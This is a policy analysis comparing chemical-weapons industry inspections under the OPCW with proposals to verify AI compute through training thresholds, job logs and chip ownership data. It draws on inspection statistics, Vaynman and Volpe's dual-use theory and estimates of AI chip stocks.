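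Because of more basic errors in declarations, inspectors went three times to an OCPF that was not subject to inspection. Finding such errors is useful, even if it does little to catch violators, because random selection depends on an accurate list of sites.

Inspectors rarely test for chemicals. They took and analysed samples at 6 of the 200 inspections in 2024, compared with 11 in 2015 and none in 2021 or 2022. At the other 194 inspections in 2024, they relied on what they could see, read and ask about. That is usually enough to tell whether a plant makes what it declared, but it is much less effective for finding out what somebody made there last month and then cleaned up.

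### Trade records that don't match

Trade reports are the treaty's second source of information about light-tier chemicals, and they require no inspector-days. When one member exports a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical to another, both report the trade, and the OPCW compares the two figures. Members' reports for 2023 covered 1,613 transfers. Of these, 807 were above the declaration threshold, and 567 of those (70 per cent) showed a discrepancy. The discrepancies involved 89 countries.

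Most discrepancies between exporters' and importers' records probably have ordinary explanations. A ship can leave port in December and arrive in January, so the two countries record the cargo in different years. Members have also applied different limits to mixtures, so an exporter may leave out a drum that the importer counts. A customs office may file a chemical under a broad code that covers several others.

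With so many mismatches, though, the comparison is a poor way to detect diversion. A real diversion would appear as one more discrepancy among several hundred, and somebody would have to follow up all of them to find it. Members reported transfers of about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, against about 9,300 tonnes for Schedule 2. Even 0.1% of the Schedule 3 trade would be about 569 tonnes, or about 19 times the amount at which a single producer has to declare its site.

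The same method works well for Schedule 1. Members declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and both sides reported 28 of them. The difference is partly because governments put in more effort, since they must notify the OPCW of Schedule 1 shipments in advance, but 29 small parcels are also much easier to match than hundreds of bulk cargoes.

Declarations also arrive late. Only 76 of the 102 members that reported on their activities in 2023 met the deadline. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 76 members that met the deadline for 2024 and 72 that met it for 2025. Kuwait sent its figures for 2024 on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. The lists of OCPFs are more current, because members updated their entries for 99.5 per cent of these plants in 2024.

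### Does a clean record mean the inspections deter anyone?

The OPCW would see a year without uncertainties if inspections deterred every potential violator, if no chemical company wanted to make weapons in the first place, or if violators worked somewhere else. The inspection record isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and it includes very little data on the lightest tier.

Ten inspections provide thin evidence about the 374 Schedule 3 sites. If 95 of the sites were breaking the rules, and inspectors always recognised a violation when they visited one, ten random visits would still miss all 95 about one time in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, ten clean visits therefore cannot rule out violations at a quarter of the sites. Nobody believes that a quarter of Schedule 3 plants are making weapons, but that judgment rests on grounds other than the ten visits.

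The limit is tighter for OCPFs because inspectors visited more of them. With 137 clean visits, the same calculation gives a limit of about 95 violators among 4,441 sites, or 2 per cent. That would be good evidence against widespread abuse, but it would not help find a secret contract at a single plant, and a single plant might be all a weapons programme needs. Both limits are optimistic because the draw is weighted and inspectors can miss violations.

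The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections by the end of August 2025, according to its background paper for a United Nations conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Evidence from inspections builds up over time, but a visit in 2003 reveals little about what the same plant is doing now.

Deterrence depends on how a potential violator sees the risk. At the 2024 rate, a Schedule 3 site has a 2.7 per cent chance of being inspected in any one year and about a 24 per cent chance over ten years. That may be enough to deter a company manager, because the profit from a secret order would be modest and the manager could go to prison. A government that wants chemical weapons has more to gain, and it can avoid inspectors by using a site it has never declared.

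Syria did this. After joining the treaty in 2013, it amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and work on six chemical agents that it had left out. A random draw from the list of declared factories could not have selected the missing sites. Syria admitted these omissions after questions from a special OPCW team that checked its declarations for gaps. By the end of 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General said that more than 100 locations may have played a part in the Syrian programme.

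Inspectors had much stronger powers at Barzah, a Syrian government research centre where the OPCW's Executive Council had ordered regular inspections with sampling and access to every room. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical. Eight rounds of inspection later, in November 2024, Syria had still not given them the information they needed to close the case. Sampling and full access produced a finding, unlike the light tier's inspections in 2024, but the OPCW could not make the government explain it.

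The best argument for light inspections starts from the fact that Syria hid its programme. If inspectors might visit ordinary factories, a government that makes weapons in one risks being caught. It may have to build a secret plant instead, which costs more and gives foreign intelligence agencies something to find. This benefit could be large, but it is nearly impossible to measure because there is no public record of the weapons projects that officials considered and gave up.

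Industry inspections fell by two thirds in 2020, during the pandemic, and stayed at that level in 2021. If frequent inspections had been the only thing preventing violations, inspectors might have found serious problems when they returned, but they recorded no uncertainties in 2024. Perhaps the possibility of an inspection was enough to deter violations, or perhaps there was nobody to deter. This is a weak test of whether frequent inspections matter, because the pandemic would also have disrupted a violator's supplies and staff.

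### The argument over numbers

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, then rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. In 2025 the OPCW again carried out 200, in 39 countries. From 2020 to 2025 it carried out 528 fewer inspections than it would have at the earlier rate, which is more than two years' worth.

Members disagree about how fast to return to 241 inspections a year. Their budget provides for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027 (OPCW, 2025), but India wanted 241 in both years. In *Agenda 10(e): Administrative and Financial Matters*, the Indian delegation to the OPCW argued that the higher number would fit within a budget that did not grow, and that members had already agreed to it in 2023. It called the change "just restoration to the previous level". In a second statement, *Agenda Item 13*, the delegation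 proposed using leftover money from 2024 if funds ran short in 2027, and asked the secretariat to save on administration. The UK government also backed a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

The budget partly supports India's argument. Between 2026 and 2027, verification funding rises from €33.2 million to €34.2 million, while the total budget falls from €82.9 million to €82.0 million. The OPCW expects to make 31 more visits for less than €1 million extra. This is only a rough guide to the cost of those visits, because the verification budget also pays for work on old and abandoned weapons.

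The OPCW may not carry out all the inspections it budgets for. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that even the 210 inspections might be impossible because of higher travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported for Reuters that by November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its yearly budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. If the pause includes factory inspections, both the 210 budgeted for 2026 and the 241 budgeted for 2027 look at risk.

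The dispute over the total number of inspections makes little difference to the lightest classes. If the OPCW returned to 241 inspections a year and divided them as it did in 2024, the average gap between inspections would shrink from 32 years to 27 for an OCPF and from 37 to 31 for a Schedule 3 site. Visiting every site in these two classes once a decade would take about 480 inspections a year, compared with the 147 they received in 2024.

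### Schedule 2 or ordinary plants?

Members also disagree about how to divide the visits. China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, have argued for years that inspections should follow the hierarchy of risk in the Schedules. On that view, a plant that handles a direct precursor of mustard gas deserves more attention than one that makes an ingredient of paint, and the OPCW should move effort from OCPFs to Schedule 2.

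Countries with many ordinary plants, such as China and India, have a practical reason to agree with the principle, though their self-interest does not make it wrong. Each visit takes up managers' and officials' time, often at a factory that has never handled a listed chemical, and usually leads to a correction to a form.

The United States and a number of European governments have pressed for more OCPF visits instead. They are concerned about the equipment, which is why the treaty covers these plants. Some of the plants switch from one complicated product to another every few weeks. A government trying to hide production might well prefer such a plant to a Schedule 2 site, where inspectors come every five or six years and look specifically for diversion.

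OCPF visits also have the advantage of reaching more countries. Only 24 countries have a Schedule 2 site open to inspection, while 80 have an inspectable OCPF, so a programme built around Schedule 2 would concentrate on far fewer countries. Many OCPFs have never been visited. The OPCW has carried out fewer industry inspections in its history than there are inspectable sites today, and many of those inspections were repeat visits to Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites.

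In 2024 the members discussed the method for choosing Schedule 2 sites and how well the random draw for OCPFs was working. In 2025 inspectors visited 49 Schedule 2 sites, seven more than the year before, and 130 OCPFs, seven fewer. They visited ten Schedule 3 sites in both years.

One Schedule 2 visit uses about as many inspector-days as two OCPF visits, so a larger shift would mean giving up about two OCPF visits for each Schedule 2 visit added. If the OPCW moved a quarter of its OCPF effort to Schedule 2, it could make about 16 more Schedule 2 visits, cutting the average gap between visits to the same Schedule 2 site from 5.5 years to about 4. The gap for OCPF sites would grow from 32 years to 43.

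That looks like a reasonable trade for deterrence. A plant manager willing to risk a violation when inspectors visit every 32 years would probably also risk one if they visited every 43, whereas the manager of a Schedule 2 plant would find a visit every four years hard to ignore. The main drawback would be less accurate OCPF declarations, because inspectors would check about 34 fewer of these plants each year.

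## What would count as weapons relevance for AI compute?

Every tier of chemical inspection starts from the identity of a chemical. A laboratory can identify sarin from a sample, whatever container it came in. Identifying an accelerator doesn't show whether it is dangerous in the same way, so a treaty that sorts compute by weapons relevance needs another criterion.

The best test of weapons relevance depends on what the treaty forbids. A treaty that limits how capable AI models may become needs a measure of how much computation goes into them. The amount of computation may hardly matter for a treaty that bans particular uses, such as attacks on power grids, because enforcing it depends on knowing what people do with a model.

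### Four places to look

| Measure | What an inspector could observe | What the inspector would miss | Nearest chemical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the chip | Model, rated speed, memory, number of chips | How the owner uses them; slower chips in large numbers | Identity of the chemical |
| Size of the installation | Power supply, cooling, networking | What the chips are working on; a job split across sites | Capacity of a plant making unlisted chemicals |
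| Size of the training run | Chip-hours, power use, operating logs | What the model learned; abilities it gained in other ways | Tonnes produced in a year |
| Purpose of the work | Records of who ran which job | False labels; harmful requests among ordinary ones | General purpose criterion |

Chip performance is the easiest of these to establish. The manufacturer publishes a chip's rated speed, which stays the same whoever owns it, and officials can check it before anyone switches the chip on. But speed doesn't show whether a chip's work is harmful, since fast and slow chips can both do harmless and harmful work. A buyer who cannot get fast chips can also link more slow ones. Ten thousand chips at a tenth of an H100's speed would in principle match a thousand H100s, though they would use more electricity and spend more time waiting for one another.

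A large installation is hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, so the site needs its own substation and a great deal of cooling. The size shows only what the operator could do, as it does at a plant that makes unlisted chemicals. Unlike the plant, though, a data centre can switch jobs without cleaning or refitting. Daley notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

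A developer can also divide a job among several sites that each look modest. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), this is becoming easier because the machines need to exchange updates less often in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success.

An inspector calculates the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they were busy. The draft agreement on superintelligence, by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would use this measure to ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare those above 10²², as Ruiloba Portilla (2026) explains in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. A thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take 29 days to reach the ban threshold,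 and ten would reach the declaration threshold in the same time. With accurate logs, an inspector could confirm such totals fairly well but would not know from them what the model had learned.

Two proposals from November 2026 suggest how someone might check what AI compute is used for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the records this would need, in which a company would log details of each job such as the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the user, the model and the kind of work. They aim to slow AI development by moving chips away from research. In their example, work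 on making models more capable falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute.

Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging. They estimate that further safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP every five days. The categories also do little to expose misuse, because a request for malicious software would count as customer service, just like a request to fix a spreadsheet.

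### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that information explains why states have limited some dual-use technologies and not others. Dual use alone cannot explain this, because almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart. Each side of an agreement must learn enough to catch the other cheating, but inspections that reveal too much may expose secrets that an enemy could exploit. Two features of a technology make this trade-off easier or harder.

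Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes: whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether makers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship scores high on all four because it has heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack. When a technology scores low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect a violation, and both are costly.

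Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy, which the authors score separately. They look at its range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, because cheaper technologies spread more easily. High integration makes inspections riskier because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the treaty. An inspector checking a limit on armed drones at a drone factory could learn how the company designs its commercial power systems and how many military drones the country could build in a war. A visit to a nuclear plant reveals much less about the rest of a country's forces.

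The two features combine into four zones:

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Permissive zone: few obstacles. 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970 | Detection constraint: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology |
| **High integration** | Disclosure constraint: states avoid or restrict inspections but can manage without them. 16 episodes, including aircraft and warships | Dead zone: states need inspections and cannot tolerate them. 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and satellites since 1970 |

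To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24, some of which changed character over time, bringing the total to 29 episodes. They scored both features for each one from the historical record, using a written codebook, and then examined what happened when states tried to negotiate limits. They looked for signed agreements and for the reasons negotiators gave when they accepted or refused inspections.

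Missile limits became easier to negotiate once missiles were easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the mid-1960s the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits on missiles.

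Military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections because the early ones were easy to distinguish. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, and in the first round Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile agreement in June 1979, so hostility between them can't fully explain why the talks failed.

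Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. This record is somewhat suspect because they scored the cases themselves. One of the five dead-zone episodes is motor vehicles, for which they record no agreement and no sign that states considered one. Governments may simply not have wanted to limit cars and trucks, so the evidence for a dead zone comes mainly from cyber weapons, drones, satellites and modern biotechnology.

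### Chemicals and AI in the theory

Chemicals score low on distinguishability. Sarin and ethylene glycol, an ordinary industrial compound, are both colourless, odourless liquids, and many plants could quickly switch from making a commercial product to making a weapon. Integration is mixed, because armies confined chemical weapons to a few specialised units while the civilian chemical industry supplies nearly every part of the economy.

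Biotechnology since 1953 has the same scores as chemicals, yet Vaynman and Volpe put it in the dead zone and put chemicals in the detection zone, where inspections are possible. They attribute the difference to commercial conditions. Chemical companies already had government inspectors in their plants, and by the 1990s their technology was old enough to hold few valuable secrets. Biotechnology companies were protecting new discoveries and fought inspections. States banned biological weapons in 1972 without any means of verification, and later attempts to add one failed.

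This history is believable, but it means the scores alone did not predict the result. For a technology with mixed integration, somebody must decide whether military or commercial secrets matter more, and Vaynman and Volpe made that decision knowing how the negotiations had ended. The age of the chemical industry may partly explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections, and a new treaty cannot reproduce that condition.

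AI chips are not among the 29 episodes, because the authors left out components and means of production. In their appendix, they quickly score semiconductors and high-performance computers as low in distinguishability and high in integration, which is the dead-zone combination. They warn against counting such cases as evidence, since states had little reason to restrict these items.

They are less cautious about AI itself, predicting that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any signs of their purpose deep in the code. AI will also spread through the armed forces and the economy, so governments will refuse to let rivals inspect their systems.

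Events since then mostly fit the prediction. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes partnerships between the defence contractor Anduril and OpenAI, and between Lockheed Martin and Meta, to bring commercial companies' models into military tools. The article contrasts this with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which had an identical first stage although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by physical measurement, but measuring a server this way won't show whether its model plans deliveries or air strikes.

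Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how others use AI rather than who has it. They accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. The Chemical Weapons Convention already takes this approach to chlorine, which was still used as a weapon at Douma.

Their own cases support another solution. States have sometimes avoided a detection problem by narrowing a ban to something they could observe. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of poison gas in war but not its production. Similarly, a compute threshold would have inspectors check how large a training run was instead of whether the model is military, which they can't determine. Violations would be easier to detect, but inspectors would still be visiting buildings full of commercial and military secrets.

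### Is there anything to inspect?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that applying arms control to AI is a category error, because arms control counts and caps weapons while AI is a general-purpose capability. In their example, the same model writes a legal brief, drafts a phishing campaign and helps to design a protein in one day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They say countries compete over chip time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity, none of which can be inspected or capped. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

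Their best evidence is a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets. The tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and roughly four of the break-ins succeeded. An inspector who measured chips, buildings or training runs would have seen an ordinary commercial service, but Anthropic had evidence of the campaign's purpose because it provided the model.

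The argument is weaker for the inputs. Engineers can move freely and weights are easy to copy, but power use can be metered and data centres can log chip time. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict export controls on chips and cloud access, which officials can't enforce without knowing where the chips are. They cite smuggling through Singapore as proof that enforcement is poor, but poor enforcement is a problem for their export controls as well as for a treaty.

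They would probably reply that export controls do not depend on China's honesty. This objection is separate and more serious. They expect China to sign an AI treaty and cheat while American courts hold American companies to it, and this would hold even if inspectors could measure compute perfectly.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent to the scarce plutonium or enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs. Governments can control who gets those materials. Advanced chips come closest because their supply depends on a handful of companies, but the article predicts that competitors will catch up in time. It also points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees.

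Chemistry provides natural boundaries, since a substance either is phosgene or isn't. There is no comparable amount of compute at which a model becomes a weapon, so any tier boundary at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP is a convention. The chemical weapons treaty's 30-tonne threshold for phosgene is also a convention, but it applies to a substance already known to be dangerous.

Others think verification can work. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, believe governments can constrain advanced AI development in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses how hard it is to prove that something did not happen, but concludes that verification "may be workable".

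Daley takes a position between these camps. Daley calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination, and produces evidence before the model is finished. Daley wants that evidence to serve as a warning. Two rivals who both expect to keep building AI might each accept some monitoring to avoid a nasty surprise, without agreeing to stop. If one of them expects a short lead to become permanent, it has no reason to take part.

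Daley also expects the measure to become less useful over time, and distinguishes three ways around a threshold. A government can hide a cluster, which is a detection problem, or spread a training run across companies or countries, which is an accounting problem. Its researchers can also find a more efficient method and build a dangerous model below the threshold. Better inspection might help with the first two but not the third, because the developer has fully complied with the treaty.

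### How well does training compute still predict capability?

For several years, developers used nearly all their training compute for pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts the share at 90 to 99 per cent. More pre-training compute reliably produced a better model, so a regulator could roughly predict a model's capability from its training compute.

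Developers now rely much more on methods applied after a model's initial training. They use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems step by step. They also have large models write training material for other models, or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). Epoch AI says these methods can use a lot of compute and that the rules often leave it out. If a company spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and then 10²⁴ on a small one that imitates it, the small model looks harmless judged by its own compute but may be nearly as capable. Regulators could partly fix this by counting the large model's contribution. That only works if they know where the training material came from, and Dodge and Hochberg believe the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western ones.

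Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because even a complete count of compute doesn't capture their effect. Estimates of that effect vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed for a given level of performance falling 2- to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10-fold from individual models, with a range of 2 to 400, and describes the method as "quite unreliable". *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold.

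The differences compound quickly. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP of training today:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time on a single H100 at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 29 years |
| 10-fold | 10²² | 9.5 months |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 32 hours |

These figures don't account for whether the model would fit in one chip's memory, and nobody knows whether the fastest rate could last three years. Still, a threshold could remain useful for a decade on the lowest estimate, while on the highest it could be useless before a treaty is ratified.

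One finding supports the slower estimates of algorithmic progress, at least for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains made between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes help large training runs far more than small ones. If that pattern holds, someone with a few dozen chips gains much less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. However, the evidence is partly extrapolated and doesn't cover reasoning models or the recent spread of distillation.

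Inference also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons longer or produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once needs only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. The first figure is ten times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and the second is a tenth of it. The paper also surveys existing threshold rules and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches any duty to inference.

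The computation has moved from training to inference, so *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of performance. It cites a report that AI already uses about four times as much compute for inference as for training. Counting all inference would bring ordinary customer service into the treaty, and might still miss a small group that runs a model for weeks on one problem, such as a flaw in a particular piece of software.

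Cost gives some protection here, since anyone who wants the extra reasoning must pay for it each time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the protection may be brief because the price of reaching any given capability falls rapidly. It also cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, so firm predictions in either direction are premature.

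### Size as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these problems. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Regulators use it to select models, which they then examine for danger. Pistillo and colleagues choose training compute because it tracks performance, every developer needs it, and officials can quantify it, estimate it before training starts and verify it afterwards. Large runs also cost millions of dollars, so a threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

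This is a good answer to the complaint that most large training runs are harmless, because a company with a harmless model would lose some time to a review, much as a paint manufacturer loses a day to chemical inspectors. It does little to address the complaint that a small run might produce a dangerous model, because runs that the filter lets through get no later review. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

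Legislators have tried to draw finer distinctions. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered new versions of those models if the developer used at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations and spent more than $10 million adapting them. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model just over the bill's limit, that would be under about 10²⁴ operations, or at most about a thirtieth of the number needed for the bill to cover the new version.

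How much the leaks matter depends on whether a treaty is meant to give warning of new capabilities or to stop old ones from spreading. The companies with the most chips also tend to use the best algorithms and the most reinforcement learning, so the first model with an alarming new ability will probably still come from a very large run. Daley's warning sign therefore looks sound for now as a way to detect new capabilities. It is much less useful for stopping their spread two or three years later, when others can reproduce them with a fraction of the compute.

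Regulators cannot keep lowering the threshold indefinitely. *The Closing Window* predicts that control through compute will become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before then, each reduction would cover more people who own chips for ordinary reasons. At 10²² FLOP, the superintelligence draft's existing threshold for declarations, a university department that ran ten H100s for a month would have to report its work.

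## How large is the legitimate use of AI chips, and does it separate safe from dangerous compute?

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates these figures from company accounts, satellite images and building permits, and it produces much of the public data on the subject. New chips take weeks or months to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

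The total is rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they would add another 33 million, bringing the total above 50 million.

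Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4 per cent of national output in early 2026, double its earlier share.

A chip with a market like this would fail the trade criteria for both Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. However dangerous it was, it could only be placed in Schedule 3, the least restrictive list.

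### Units, sites and money

"Large commercial quantities" can mean that sellers ship many units, many places have the item, or a lot of money depends on it. The drafters of the chemical treaty had little need to separate these meanings because they usually go together. For example, chlorine is common and sarin rare by all three measures. Whether AI hardware exists in large commercial quantities depends on which measure an official uses.

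Epoch AI has estimates for individual chips. These are for the first quarter of 2024:

| Chip | Units | H100-equivalents | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 551,000 | 551,000 | $13.8 billion |
| Google TPU v5e | 416,000 | 83,000 | $1.1 billion |
| Nvidia H20 | 139,000 | 21,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 100,000 | 35,000 | $1.5 billion |

Google's chip came close to Nvidia's best sellers in units but had less than a sixth of their computing power. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, sold a third as many units as Google's chip but brought in 50% more money. The two sums are not quite comparable, because Google's is what it pays its supplier and Nvidia's is what customers pay.

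Chips also get faster, so a count of units understates growth. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, Google's main partner in making these chips, shipped about 800,000, 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Gaming hardware shows the widest gap between unit sales and revenue. PC owners buy tens of millions of graphics cards a year, by common industry estimates. Nvidia, which makes most of them, sold only about 2.7 million of its main AI chips in 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership attributes 88 per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year to data centres, leaving at most 12 per cent for gaming cards and everything else. Gaming cards therefore outsell AI chips by perhaps ten to one, but AI chips bring in at least seven times as much revenue. The gaming cards have considerable combined computing power, but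 they are spread across millions of homes and linked by nothing faster than internet connections, which makes them poorly suited to training a large model.

The answer is different again if size is measured by the number of sites. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covers 99 sites, most of them in the United States. Together they could draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand, of which 15.7 gigawatts is for computing equipment and the rest for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this list estimates that the sites hold 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. By comparison, the OPCW had 400 declared Schedule 3 sites in 2024.

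In its cost model, Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. On that basis, the 99 sites cost about $600 billion, or $6 billion each.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. Smaller cloud companies, a few AI developers and unidentified buyers owned the remaining quarter.

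AI developers don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Anthropic also agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that its competitor xAI had built for itself, and part of the larger Colossus 2, elsewhere in the city. A treaty that took declarations only from owners, as the chemical treaty takes them from plants, would have recorded no change at Colossus 1 when Anthropic replaced xAI as its user.

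Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX) 0.6 million. The total of 6.1 million was 38 per cent of the world's working compute if 16 million H100-equivalents were running, or about half if 12 million were. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their chips.

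Much of the rest does work that no proposed AI treaty would restrict. Google and Meta use a large share of their chips to choose which ads and posts people see. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta split its compute about evenly between these systems and its most advanced AI. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's models. Smaller developers, biology laboratories and robotics companies also use AI chips.

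OpenAI is the only leading developer with a published breakdown of how it uses its compute. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development. In 2024 research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments (trial runs to test ideas) rather than to the final training of models for release.

The final run can therefore be a very small part of the total. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Working at 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. A run the size of Grok 4's would take up about 2 per cent of that, less than the 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen hope better safeguards for job logs could achieve. This is a worse form of the chemical inspectors' difficulty with phosgene,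 where a small error in a large flow could hide a dangerous amount.

### Danger and trade in the same building

Chemicals that are useful as weapons usually have little commercial use. Sarin works as a weapon because a tiny amount kills, and no manufacturer has a use for that property. A state that wants sarin must make it in a place where almost nobody else is making anything similar. Phosgene is an exception, since the reactivity that damages the lungs also makes it useful for producing plastics.

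Customers pay for the same property that makes an AI cluster dangerous, its computing capacity. With training capacity as the measure of weapons relevance, each H100-equivalent contributes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 per cent of peak speed. Epoch AI's cost model implies a price of roughly $30,000 to $50,000 per H100-equivalent at the five largest known sites. A site's training capacity and price both grow with its number of H100-equivalents, so a site worth ten times as much can usually train a given model in about a tenth of the time.

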